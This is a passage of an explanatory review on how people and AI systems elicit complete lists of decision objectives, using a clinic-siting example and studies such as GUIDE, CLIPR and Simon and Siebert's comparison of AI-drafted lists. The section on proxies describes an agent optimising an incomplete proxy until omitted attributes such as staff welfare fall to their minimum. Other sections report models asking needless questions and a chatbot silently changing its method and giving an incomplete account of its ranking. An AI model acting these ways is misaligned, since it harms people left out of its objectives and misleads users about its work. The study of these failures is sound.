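The experiment Bond and colleagues proposed would use a hypothetical choice. Several studies have looked at real decisions, but each tests something slightly different from whether people's lists of objectives are complete.

Nutt's *How Decision Makers Evaluate Alternatives and the Influence of Complexity* (1998) examined 317 strategic decisions by organisations and recorded the number of criteria used in each decision. Bond and colleagues cite this work as showing that a wider set of criteria leads to better decisions. However, organisations that consider more criteria may also have more time, money or expertise, any of which could explain their success.

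Banks and Gamblin (2022), in *Successful everyday decision making*, followed people's own decisions, such as what to cook or whether to apply for a job. In one experiment, participants listed up to six attributes that mattered to them and rated each option on those attributes. They also wrote down the first thoughts or images each option brought to mind and rated how good or bad those were. A week later, they reported how satisfied they were with the outcome. The attribute ratings explained about 8% of the variation in satisfaction, and adding the ratings of thoughts and images raised this to about 22%.

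One explanation is that the images captured things people cared about but had left off their lists. Another, which the researchers raise, is that two imperfect measures have different errors and so predict better together. The study also partly tests whether one attribute is enough. The first attribute people listed did not predict their later satisfaction by itself, although the full list did. But the first attribute to come to mind may not be the most important.

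Randomised trials in medicine have tested methods that help patients work out what matters to them before choosing a treatment. The meta-analysis *Clarifying Values* covers 33 articles on these methods. Explicit methods reduced the share of choices that conflicted with patients' values by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 6). Multicriteria decision analysis, the family of methods used in the clinic example, did better than the others. These trials show that making values explicit helps a little, but they did not vary how complete the set of values was. And if researchers judge choices only against the values patients state, they can't detect a conflict with a value that nobody mentioned.

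People may also fail to notice the benefit. *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024) studied a method that infers what matters to patients from a series of trade-offs. Patients' choices matched their values better, but the patients did not feel clearer about those values or less torn about the decision. An AI agent therefore shouldn't judge a set of objectives by how confident the user feels.

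### When an agent searches for the best action

So far the options have been fixed. Site A is bad for staff, but nobody made it worse to save money. An AI agent that designs the whole clinic could do that. If its only objectives were travel time, cost and noise, it might shrink the staff room, cut pay and lengthen shifts, then spend the savings on shuttle buses for patients.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove how far this can go. Their model makes the following assumptions:

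- A person values $L$ attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better.
- Resources are limited, and more of any attribute always uses up more of them.
- Each attribute has a minimum level.
- The agent receives a fixed proxy, a stand-in for what the person wants, which depends on only $J$ of the attributes, where $J < L$.
- The agent keeps improving the proxy until it can go no higher.

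Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could raise the proxy by lowering that attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on one the proxy includes, so the state would not be final. This holds even if the proxy omits only one attribute in a hundred.

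One of their examples is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being. The true utility is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The table shows this example with invented starting levels, a minimum of zero for each attribute and a proxy equal to revenue plus engagement.

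| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Best balance | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The agent helps at first because revenue and engagement start low. Once it passes the best balance, it does harm, and the designers end up worse off than when they started. The proxy rises throughout, so watching it would give them no warning.

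Here the minimum of zero limits the loss, but the second theorem covers cases where an omitted attribute can fall much further. For any level of utility, however low, optimising the proxy will push utility down to that level or below if the minimum of some omitted attribute is low enough. This is guaranteed if and only if, for every level of utility, the set of possible states that are at least that good is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can produce this condition. Cutting another minute from the journey eventually gives patients almost no benefit, but the agent still worsens the staff's working conditions to do it.

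Most of these assumptions fail in a choice between two existing sites. The agent can only pick one, and the worst possible outcome for staff is site A's score of 0.3. In wider decisions, employment law limits how far pay and hours can worsen. Some objectives also support each other instead of competing for resources. For example, keeping staff reduces recruitment costs, so an agent that minimises cost may protect retention even if retention is not one of its objectives. People also tend to stop when a plan is good enough, and change their aims when someone complains. The theorem becomes more relevant as an agent gains more freedom to invent plans and acts for longer without review.

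In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a related result for agents whose fixed objective scores only outcomes. Under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent of this kind tends to cause a catastrophe. To prevent this through the objective alone, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions, because causing that much damage takes skill. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount also produces valuable outcomes, much as stopping the recommender at the best balance would.

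Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two other remedies. In the first, the agent leaves every unmentioned attribute as it found it. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain, but the agent has to avoid disturbing things nobody has told it about. In the second, the person keeps revising the proxy. If the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough between reviews, the person can guarantee improvement without a complete list of attributes, by always listing those where a small increase currently matters most.

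However, this second remedy assumes that the person knows all $L$ attributes but cannot convey them all at once. The students who forgot their own top objectives had a different problem. A resident who reviews the clinic's plans every month will not list staff retention if she never thinks of it, though she may think of it when the nurses start to leave.

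## AI interviewers: choosing the next question and knowing when to stop

A resident who wouldn't think of staff retention on her own might do so if someone asked her the right question. Language models can ask questions at little expense, and researchers have built several systems that interview people about what they want. This line of work starts with GATE, which Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues introduced in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023). *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes GATE as a language model that asks a person open-ended questions and then consults the transcript to make decisions for them. GATE never turns the transcript into a short list that the person could check or correct.

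Later systems keep an explicit record of what they have learned, and many replace open questions with narrower ones. Instead of asking a resident "What would you want from a new clinic?", a system might offer her a pairwise choice, showing her two sites and asking which she prefers. She can bring up anything in reply to the open question, but a program then has to interpret what she says. The pairwise choice has only two possible answers, so a program can work out beforehand what it would learn from each.

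People do not always pick the option that suits them better, and the program has to allow for that. Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, use a standard formula in which the chance of choosing A over B depends on how far apart their values are:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)/T}}$$

Here $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the person's values for the two options, and $T$, set to 0.5, controls how random the choices are. In the earlier clinic example, one site scored 0.665 and the other 0.600. By this formula, someone with those values would pick the better site only 53% of the time. A program therefore learns very little from a single choice between two close options.

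### Expected information gain

Most systems that choose their questions mathematically use some version of expected information gain. The program assigns probabilities to the things that might be true of the person, written $\theta$, and measures its uncertainty as entropy, $H(\theta) = -\sum p \log_2 p$. The unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The expected information gain of a question $q$ is the entropy now minus the average entropy after hearing the answer $a$:

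$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_a\left[H(\theta \mid a)\right]$$

Suppose an agent is trying to identify a resident's main concern about the clinic. It assigns a probability of 50% to travel time, 25% to cost and 25% to noise, for an entropy of 1.5 bits. It is considering two questions and assumes she will answer truthfully.

| Question | Entropy after "yes" | Entropy after "no" | Average entropy afterwards | Expected gain |
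|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is travel time your main concern? | 0 bits (50% likely) | 1 bit (50% likely) | 0.50 bits | 1.00 bit |
| Is noise your main concern? | 0 bits (25% likely) | 0.92 bits (75% likely) | 0.69 bits | 0.81 bits |

The agent asks about travel time first. If she says no, cost and noise are equally likely, and one more question settles the matter.

Now suppose this resident uses a wheelchair and mainly wants a step-free entrance. She truthfully says that neither travel time nor cost is her main concern, and the agent wrongly concludes that noise must be. The entropy of its beliefs is now zero, so it has no reason to ask anything else.

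A better choice of question would not have helped, because the agent gives step-free access a probability of zero. It therefore predicts a "no" to any question about step-free access and calculates an information gain of exactly zero. The information-gain rule can only narrow uncertainty about dimensions the system already represents, so it cannot by itself reveal a missing one.

Adding "something else" to the agent's possibilities only partly solves this. If that category gets a 10% probability and the others shrink in proportion, asking whether her main concern is something else gains 0.47 bits, while asking about travel time gains 0.99. The agent therefore asks about travel time first, and if she says yes, it never asks the "something else" question. That question is also close to the simple invitation to add more, which achieved almost nothing in the 2010 prompting experiments.

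Open questions let people name objectives that aren't on the program's list. But the program can't calculate the expected gain of an open question, because that requires the possible answers and their probabilities, and it has neither for an objective missing from its list. Designers therefore need another rule for when to ask open questions and what to do with the answers.

### Finding new dimensions in GUIDE

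GUIDE, which Tiwari and colleagues tested on investment advice, splits the interview into two phases. In the discovery phase, which lasts at least two turns, it looks only for dimensions, things the client might care about, such as risk or fees. A language model scores each client response against the dimensions already listed, notes any idea that matches none of them, and may propose a new dimension.

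GUIDE admits a proposed dimension only if it corresponds to measured features of the portfolios, covers something the existing dimensions do not, and avoids combining features that pull in opposite directions. Information gain plays no part in this decision. In the clinic illustration, if the city's records had no column for step-free access, GUIDE would reject that objective even if the resident clearly asked for it. GUIDE logs its rejections, so a planner could read the log and collect the missing data.

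In the calibration phase, GUIDE selects from pairwise choices, direct comparisons of two dimensions, and questions about firm rules, such as a limit on risk. It asks the question with the highest expected information gain, after some corrections. It holds 200 candidate sets of weights, each of which ranks the portfolios, and measures entropy over these rankings, so a question scores well only if the answer could change the order of the portfolios. The language model keeps looking for new dimensions in the background, and finding one can return the interview to the discovery phase.

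Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on five simulated investors, each played by a language model with hidden weights. They ran 50 interviews of 15 turns with each investor and measured regret, the value the investor loses by taking the recommended portfolio instead of the best of the 75 available. They also tested OPEN, a 2024 method that chooses pairwise questions by information gain, using features that a language model generates.

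| Method | Average regret, turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | 0.678 | 0.560 | 0.455 |
| GUIDE with pairwise choices only | 0.442 | 0.233 | 0.077 |
| The same, plus starting assumptions from a survey of investors | 0.444 | 0.237 | 0.081 |
| The same, plus the survey and the discovery phase | 0.279 | 0.042 | 0.027 |
| Full GUIDE, with every type of question | 0.278 | 0.038 | 0.081 |

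Having the right dimensions seems to have mattered more than choosing the best question about them. OPEN's regret was still two thirds of its initial level after 15 questions, probably because its ten invented features did not capture how the portfolios differed. Within GUIDE, the survey made no difference without the discovery phase, and adding discovery cut regret at turn 5 by more than four fifths.

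The full system also got worse after turn 5. Tiwari and colleagues think some late questions looked informative but disturbed estimates that were already good. Stopping at the right time can therefore improve accuracy as well as save effort. In normal use, GUIDE stops when its entropy has stayed low for several turns and its recommendation hasn't changed after a few final comparisons chosen to overturn it. But both the entropy and the comparisons cover only the dimensions GUIDE has found.

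Unlike real clients, the simulated investors could not forget what they wanted, so GUIDE only had to discover dimensions missing from its own list. The business students in the earlier experiments had overlooked some of their own objectives, and the simulations do not show whether GUIDE would help people notice such omissions.

### Learning from other people's preferences

An interviewer can sometimes learn about a preference without asking about it, because preferences tend to be correlated. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses these correlations in CAPE, a system that adapts a language model's explanations to each user. CAPE learns from other users' complete profiles how preferences on 15 criteria are related. It then asks a new user five questions, chosen for what they are likely to reveal about her whole profile, and predicts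 her preferences on all 15 criteria. For instance, if she rejects a conversational tone, CAPE may ask next about formal definitions.

Bose and colleagues scored the resulting explanations from 0 (written with no knowledge of the user's preferences) to 100 (written with full knowledge of them). Across four subjects, CAPE averaged 80.8. A language model that had learned to ask questions by trial and error averaged 68.5. In mathematics, it asked every user the same questions.

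However, most of CAPE's success came from using the population's average preferences. Assigning these to everyone, without asking any questions, scored 75.5, so asking five questions added only about five points. Choosing the questions well added even less, since six random questions did as well as five chosen ones.

These users were also simulated, and the 15 criteria were fixed in advance. Bose and colleagues leave the discovery of new dimensions to future work, and say that CAPE does not help people form preferences they have not yet considered. CAPE always asks five questions, so it does not address the problem of when to stop.

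### When the model decides it has asked enough

Hyk and Saisubramanian's system, CLIPR, lets the language model decide when to stop. The model starts with about ten example tasks for a household robot, each with several possible actions, such as serving iced tea, cola or hot coffee when the user requests a drink. It looks for ways the actions differ, such as temperature or sweetness, and asks about any that the conversation has not settled. After each answer, it judges whether it could write down all the user's preferences. If so, it ends the interview and writes a numbered list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold."

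Hyk and Saisubramanian tried this with 30 people, who each answered up to five questions. On kitchen tasks similar to the examples, CLIPR picked the preferred action 84% of the time and GATE 70%. On less familiar tasks, CLIPR scored 87% and GATE 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. With simulated users, CLIPR scored 95% on the similar tasks and 98% on the less familiar ones. Those scores are averages over four language models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests real people are harder to interview than simulated ones.

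Nearly all participants (96.7%) agreed that CLIPR's rules accurately represented their preferences. This is good evidence of precision but weak evidence of recall, because people who overlook half of their objectives are unlikely to notice when those objectives are missing from a list.

The model can reasonably stop once the conversation has settled every dimension on which the examples differ, if those examples resemble the decisions ahead. But Hyk and Saisubramanian measured how well the finished rules worked, not how often the model stopped too soon, and the examples limit what the model can recognise as missing. Suppose an agent prepares to interview residents by studying ten possible clinic sites, all with level entrances. It has no reason to ask about step-free access, and doesn't need to if the city chooses one of those ten. But if the city later considers an old building with steps,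 the agent's list will lack an objective that now matters.

CLIPR guards against this by tracking how often the user accepts the robot's actions while it works. It can ask another question when its accuracy falls unusually far below its past average, and it adopts revised rules only if they do at least as well as the current ones on decisions it has already checked. In simulations, this improved its accuracy even when it started with no rules or with the opposite of the user's preferences. But the method relies on learning from many small household decisions, and a city building a clinic makes that decision only once.

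For a decision like that, researchers could test the stopping rule by letting the model finish its interview, then telling the resident that people usually miss many of their objectives and asking her for three more. If she readily names three that matter to her, the model stopped too soon.

### How much an AI interview recovers

Software developers have long had to interview clients about their requirements, the things a new system must do. *LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025) tested whether a chatbot built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, could conduct these interviews. In 33 interviews, participants, mostly computer science students, played the owner of a hair salon or a ski resort after reading a description of the business. The researchers had drawn up a list of requirements from each description, 8 for the salon and 12 for the resort, so they could measure how much of the list each interview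 recovered.

The chatbot fully elicited 60.94% of the requirements and partly elicited another 12.76%. Its prompt was three sentences long, with instructions to ask a lot of questions but keep to one topic at a time. The chatbot did no better at eliciting requirements with a much longer prompt containing detailed interviewing guidelines, although reviewers noticed somewhat fewer mistakes.

A recall of about 61% is hard to interpret. The task was easier than a real interview in one way, because the students had just read what their character wanted and didn't have to work it out. But the researchers checked only the summary of each interview, so a requirement that a student mentioned could still count as missing if the summary left it out.

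The study also does not show whether a person would have recovered a larger share of the requirements. Korn and colleagues compared the chatbot with human interviewers only on how noticeable certain mistakes were, such as asking vague questions or failing to summarise. On that measure, the chatbot did about as well as student interviewers with some training. The 18 student interviews came from an earlier study.

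With the short prompt, every requirement came up in at least one interview, so combining interviews would have filled the gaps. About 15% of the chatbot's questions in that version introduced something new, such as whether the salon owner wanted a loyalty programme. These questions can uncover a missing requirement, but the researchers found that these questions sometimes steered the conversation, much as early examples affected the business students' lists.

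The chatbot also ended interviews quickly when the client seemed busy or uninterested, sometimes without summarising or asking who else it should consult. This is considerate, but it means an interview can end because the client is tired of it rather than because the list of objectives is complete.

### What questions do to the person answering

Even useful questions can make people less careful about the recommendation that follows. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock or renting a flat. Half answered two questions about their preferences before seeing an AI assistant's recommendation, and the other half saw it straight away. Each participant received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement displayed on the screen. For example, if someone preferred to install the lock herself, the assistant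 might recommend one she could install but that would arrive after the deadline.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Feeling that the assistant understood them, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 |

People who had answered the assistant's questions had some reason to accept more of its recommendations, because it used their answers to tailor them. But their acceptance of faulty recommendations rose almost as much as their acceptance of correct ones. They also felt less need to double-check, although they did not trust the assistant more in general.

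The effect was strongest on the topics that the assistant had asked about. People accepted 60% of the recommendations when the fault concerned one of those topics and 43% when it concerned something else. Zheng and colleagues could not tell whether this was because people had been asked or because they saw their own preferences reflected in the answer.

Users could place the same misplaced confidence in an agent's list of objectives. Suppose a resident tells the agent she takes the bus, and it writes "minimise driving time". She may approve this because the agent has just asked about her journey. A missing objective would probably be even harder to spot, since there would be no wrong words to notice, though the experiment did not test this. Zheng and colleagues suggest running extra automatic checks on the topics an assistant has asked about, and prompting users to compare the result with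 their requirements.

### Asking, assuming or declining

Since questions cost people time and attention, an agent should ask only those it needs to. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, give a precise rule for decisions in which the possible preferences are known. Write $\Gamma(p)$ for the set of options that would be acceptable if the person's preferences were $p$. The agent can act without asking if at least one option belongs to all of these sets:

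$$\bigcap_{p} \Gamma(p) \neq \varnothing$$

If every possible $p$ allows some option but no single option suits every $p$, the agent should ask the question that distinguishes between the possible values of $p$. If the constraints rule out every option, learning more about preferences won't help, and the agent should propose the smallest permitted change to the constraints.

In the earlier clinic example, site B is better than site A whether or not the city cares about noise, so an agent that is unsure about noise can choose B without asking. It would have to ask about staff retention, because A is better if retention does not matter. If both sites cost too much, the agent should propose raising the budget.

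Li and colleagues tested this on 4,320 problems, such as choosing an apartment or scheduling a meeting. The problems came in pairs, and only one in each pair called for a question or a changed constraint. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, chose the right step 93% of the time. Most of its errors (303 of 321) were interventions on problems where it could simply have acted, as were 468 of the 551 errors by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The opposite error, answering when a preference is undetermined, is one way that models invent preferences.

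On half of the problems, the researchers specified exactly what an answer should contain and asked for evidence, such as the best option under each possible preference. These more explicit instructions raised Astra's accuracy from 93% to 98%. A designer could similarly require an agent to show, before it asks a question, that two possible answers would lead to different choices.

An agent can use the rule to judge when it knows enough about the objectives on its list, but not whether the list is complete. If nobody has mentioned staff retention, site A wins whether or not noise matters, so an agent following the rule chooses A without asking, even though A is the wrong site.

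Sometimes an agent should decline to choose because it lacks information that any sound decision would need. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, a team from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, trained six small language models to recognise such cases. One example concerns whether to offer academic support to a student who may drop out. If unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, support is worthwhile when the chance of dropping out is at least

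$$p^* = \frac{100}{100 + 1{,}000} \approx 9\%$$

Calculating the threshold requires both of these costs. In half of the test cases, the researchers replaced one or both with irrelevant text of the same length, such as how many minutes the support takes. The model then had to identify what was missing and decline to decide.

Before training, when asked for a short answer, the models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in 11% to 43% of cases. After training, one model did so in 85% of cases and the other five in at least 93%. But the trained models were not as good at making the decision when both costs were present, so the researchers passed those cases to a separate model trained only to decide. For five of the six models, this combination got the whole task right 88% to 99% of the time.

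The training therefore worked, but on a narrow version of the problem in which only two things could be missing, and the models learned what both were. An agent interviewing residents about a clinic would need a list of possible objectives before it could check for gaps in the same way.

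## AI-drafted lists compared with experts' lists

A language model can draft a list of objectives for a clinic from a one-sentence description, without interviewing anyone. To find out how good such drafts are, Simon and Siebert compared them with lists that experienced decision analysts had published in six papers in the journal *Decision Analysis*. Each paper explains how its objectives were developed, and all six concern decisions by organisations or governments. No single expert list could serve as the standard for a personal decision, because two people facing the same one can reasonably want different things.

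### Twelve lists for six decisions

Simon and Siebert gave each decision to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with two prompts. The simple prompt was the sort of request a layperson might make. For one decision, it asked for objectives for "measures for the evacuation of large buildings" and told the model to begin each with "maximize" or "minimize". The detailed prompt added definitions of Keeney's nine properties and an instruction to list fundamental objectives, not means objectives. The researchers described each decision in their own words to make the model less likely to reproduce the published paper.

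The researchers separately rated all twelve lists on each property from 1 to 7. Their ratings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.93. They then settled on joint scores and showed them to at least one author of each original paper. These authors found the scores generally reasonable but suggested a few changes. One said the objectives missing from the AI's lists were relatively unimportant, so the researchers raised the completeness scores for that decision.

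| Property | Median score of the twelve lists |
|---|---|
| Understandable | 6.25 |
| Controllable | 5 |
| Measurable | 5 |
| Operational | 5 |
| Essential | 3 |
| Nonredundant | 3 |
| Complete | 2.75 |
| Decomposable | 2.75 |
| Concise | 2 |

The model wrote good individual objectives but poor sets. The individual objectives did badly on only one property, "essential", because many were not crucial to comparing the options.

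The ratings for completeness and "essential" roughly correspond to recall and precision, so the model scored poorly on both of the things an agent most needs. But the ratings aren't percentages, so a score of 2.75 out of 7 doesn't mean that a list contained 39% of the experts' objectives.

Eleven of the twelve lists had exactly 20 objectives, and the other had 15. Decisions as different as evacuating a building and assessing a soldier are unlikely to both need exactly 20, so the model was probably writing to a familiar length instead of stopping once it had covered the decision. As a result, the lists were too long and still had gaps.

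### What twenty objectives left out

| Decision | Completeness, simple prompt | Completeness, detailed prompt | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuating large buildings | 1.5 | 1.5 | Risks to responders, the property's operations, the impact on friends and relatives |
| Assessing junior soldiers | 2.5 | 3.5 | Motivation, resilience, confidence, self-esteem and work ethic (simple prompt) |
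| Military energy use | 6 | 5.5 | Very little |
| Cybersecurity planning | 1.5 | 3 | Almost all the specific impacts of an attack (simple prompt) |
| Automated driving | 2 | 2 | Speed and comfort |
| Early-stage drug development | 5 | 5 | The economic cost to society |

The omitted objectives are familiar ones. Anyone who has ridden in a car has a view on speed and comfort, and GPT-4o mini's training text must have contained plenty about firefighters getting hurt. The model probably had the relevant knowledge, just as the business students knew their own career plans. If so, asking it who else might be harmed in an evacuation could have led it to add responders' safety, though Simon and Siebert did not try a follow-up question.

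Means objectives made up much of the AI-drafted lists. The lists for automated driving included "Minimize Response Time" and "Minimize False Positives and Negatives", which matter mainly because they prevent crashes. Weighting each of them alongside safety would count safety three times. The researchers treated a missing fundamental objective as covered if a group of means objectives fully covered it without overlapping, so confusing means with fundamental objectives does not fully explain the low completeness scores.

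Keeney reviewed the two evacuation lists. He thought them "better than most individuals could create" but said that "neither list should be used for a quality decision analysis", because an analysis should compare options only on fundamental objectives. The two lists tied for the lowest completeness score in the study. If Keeney is right that most individuals couldn't match them, most people would do very badly at this task alone, which fits the evidence that people forget roughly half of their own objectives.

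His comparison is based on long experience, though, not measurement, since nobody asked ordinary people to write lists for the same six decisions. *Assessing the Quality of Large Language Models and Human Inputs* (Abbas, Hupman and Monger, 2026) proposes a framework for judging what both people and language models contribute to a decision, with two benchmark case studies.

### Better instructions, shorter lists

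The detailed prompt barely helped. Each of the six decisions had nine scores, giving 54 comparisons between the two prompts. With the detailed prompt, 15 scores rose, ten of them by only half a point, and six fell. The model largely failed to follow the explicit instruction to leave out means objectives.

Simon and Siebert then tried two stronger techniques, stepwise guidance and expert critique, on the cybersecurity and drug development decisions. For the guidance, they added nine devices that Keeney uses to help people articulate their objectives, such as writing a wish list for an ideal option. For the critique, they told the model what was wrong with its first list and asked for a new one. They might point out that two objectives interacted, but not how to restate them. The table compares the detailed prompt alone with the detailed prompt plus both techniques.

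| | Cybersecurity, before | Cybersecurity, after | Drug development, before | Drug development, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of objectives | 20 | 6 | 20 | 6 |
| Essential | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Nonredundant | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Decomposable | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Concise | 2 | 4.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Complete | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |

The techniques worked much better together than apart. On cybersecurity, either one alone raised the score for nonredundancy from 2 to only 2.5.

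Removing 14 objectives hardly changed how much of the decision the lists covered, so most of them were clutter. Cutting them is worthwhile because counting the same concern twice can change which option is chosen. But completeness rose by one point in one case and fell by half a point in the other, so the techniques did little to fill gaps in the lists. This is probably because a critic can see redundant objectives in a list but has to think of missing ones. The researchers also held back to avoid giving the model the answers, whereas an expert working on a real decision could add the missing objective.

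A short list can also be poor. When the researchers tried some of their prompts on other models, Google's Gemini consistently produced fewer objectives. Given the simple prompt about military energy, it listed six. Five were about using less energy or cleaner energy, and the sixth was about the resilience of critical infrastructure. None mentioned cost, personnel safety or the ability to carry out missions.

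### How much weight the scores can bear

All the scored lists for the six decisions came from GPT-4o mini. Simon and Siebert also ran some of the prompts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-2, and report that the main results held, except that Gemini's lists were shorter. They found a similar pattern for three more decisions from papers in other journals. But they scored only one list per prompt, and a language model can give different lists in response to the same prompt, so differences of half a point between prompts could easily be due to chance.

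The researchers were also the raters, and they had a connection to two of the expert lists. Simon co-wrote the paper on military energy, and Siebert co-wrote the one on drug development. The AI scored highest for completeness on these two decisions, so there is no sign that the raters marked it down to defend their own work. Perhaps people who know a decision well are better at recognising its objectives when they are worded differently.

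They explain the energy result differently. The original paper took its objectives from public documents, which GPT-4o mini had probably seen in training. If so, the model's most complete lists show that it could retrieve objectives somebody had already written down, not that it could work them out. Without the energy lists, the median completeness score falls from 2.75 to 2.25. Retrieval is still useful, since many public decisions come with policy documents. A city planning a clinic could give the model its own health and transport strategies instead of hoping they were in the training data.

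Comparison with an expert list can also underrate an AI's list. The AI lists for military energy and cybersecurity all included scalability, which neither original paper mentions. If the experts had missed an important objective, an AI list that included it could lose marks for an inessential objective and would gain none for completeness. The researchers tried to allow for this. For example, they did not penalise the drug development lists for objectives about the company's whole portfolio, because a broader reading of the decision was reasonable. But they could only make allowances for objectives whose value they recognised.

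### A more favourable verdict, from car buying

Bohanec, Rajkovič and Rajkovič (2025) were far more impressed in *An Experimental Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They tested ChatGPT-o3 and DeepSeek-V3 on each stage of DEX, a decision method that grades options in words such as "good" and "adequate" and combines the grades using rules. Posing as an ordinary buyer, they asked for criteria for choosing an electric car in Slovenia for up to €35,000. Both chatbots produced long, organised lists in about a minute. The researchers, who have decades of experience with DEX, called this the most important single contribution of language models to such analysis and thought it could save days or even weeks of work.

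DeepSeek's list had 22 items under eight headings, from range to resale value, but it omitted crash-safety ratings and environmental impact, both of which appeared in the hierarchy ChatGPT later built. It also listed both battery size and range, while noting that larger batteries offer more range. The list therefore had the same two faults as GPT-4o mini's lists. Bohanec and colleagues describe their study as exploratory; they had no expert list for comparison and judged the results subjectively.

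The two research teams also had different aims. Bohanec and colleagues wanted a starting point for a user to check, while Simon and Siebert wanted to know whether a list was ready to use. A list with a few gaps and a lot of clutter can be a useful starting point without being ready to use. The topic may matter too, because online discussions of buying a car are common, while few people discuss how to evaluate evacuation measures.

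The chatbots became less reliable after drafting the list. Their assumptions about what mattered most were generic, so a buyer with unusual priorities had to check and correct them. They also changed the criteria, scales or method between prompts without notice. ChatGPT built a hierarchy with 29 measures, but when it later explained how it had ranked the cars, it mentioned only a few of them. It had also switched from rules to numerical weights without being asked. An agent can therefore draft a reasonable set of objectives and then fail to apply it. Bohanec and colleagues recommend moving the finished list into specialised software that keeps it fixed.

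### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Simon and Siebert's comparison with a model from 2026, and their scores come from much weaker systems than those in use at the end of 2026. Newer models may well follow the instruction about means objectives, which GPT-4o mini largely ignored. It is harder to guess whether they also leave fewer gaps, because even the stronger techniques did little to improve completeness.

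The closest test comes from *CritLens* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-5.2 in a system that helps people choose products, such as printers for a remote team. GPT-5.2 first drafts four to six broad criteria from the user's stated goal, each with two to four narrower ones. The system then cuts customer reviews into short snippets, groups them by meaning, and has the model identify which groups its criteria cover. In the case studies, the first draft covered less than 60% of the snippets.

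That figure does not measure the model's recall, because snippets that belonged to no group counted as uncovered, even if they contained nothing useful, and a popular complaint counted once for every snippet that mentioned it. Still, a draft based on the goal alone evidently left out much of what customers write about. In one of the paper's examples, a procurement officer reads that a printer's driver stopped working after a macOS update and realises that compatibility is a key requirement. A head of procurement who advised the researchers had tried using ChatGPT to analyse reviews directly, but found the reports "too generic", with the details that mattered most missing.

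Wu and colleagues therefore show users where the gaps are. The user selects a cluster of unexplained snippets, the model proposes two or three new criteria based on them, and the user decides which to adopt. Users adopted one or two per round. For the clinic, planners could use complaints to existing clinics in place of reviews. If a tenth of the complaints were about heavy doors and no objective covered door weight, the planners would have a specific gap to discuss.

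In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), an analogous test in software development, AI agents planned and wrote programs while a simulated user pointed out requirements they had missed. Most models addressed many of these requirements after the feedback. GPT 5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 eventually addressed more than 90% of the goals on average, though Kimi K2.6 fell well short. But the simulated user, like GUIDE's simulated investors, could not forget a requirement, so a real client would probably correct an agent's draft less thoroughly.

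### Why people should write their own list first

People who see a plausible draft rarely write an alternative. *Just-In-Time Objectives* (2025) describes a system that infers an objective for the task a user is working on. When participants could choose one of its suggestions or write their own objective, they chose a suggestion 97.8% of the time. The suggestions may have been good, since participants rated at least three quarters of the system's objectives useful or very useful. But choosing a suggestion also takes less effort than writing an objective, and the 97.8% figure doesn't show how many participants would have written something different if they had seen no suggestions.

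Earlier AI suggestions were less popular. Simon and Siebert report that in *A cautionary tale about AI-generated goal suggestions* (Lieder, Chen and colleagues, 2022), people in three different settings preferred randomly selected goals to AI-generated ones. The study came out shortly before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about the quality of suggestions from current language models. The lessons Lieder and colleagues drew are more relevant today, and include helping people work out how valuable different goals are to them and preserving their sense of autonomy.

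*Optimized but Unowned* (2026) describes an experiment in which 470 people reflected on what they wanted, and then either they or a language model wrote the final goal. According to a summary by Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people were more likely to act on goals they had written themselves because they felt more ownership of them. This was true even though the AI's goals were equally relevant and better formulated.

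These were personal goals, which depend more on motivation than a city's criteria for a clinic do. But councillors also have to stand by their objectives, especially when the analysis favours a site they dislike, and they may find it easier to disown a list they approved but didn't write. Molinaro and colleagues favour having the AI propose and revise goals while people shape and endorse the ones it will work from.

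### From 21 objectives to six

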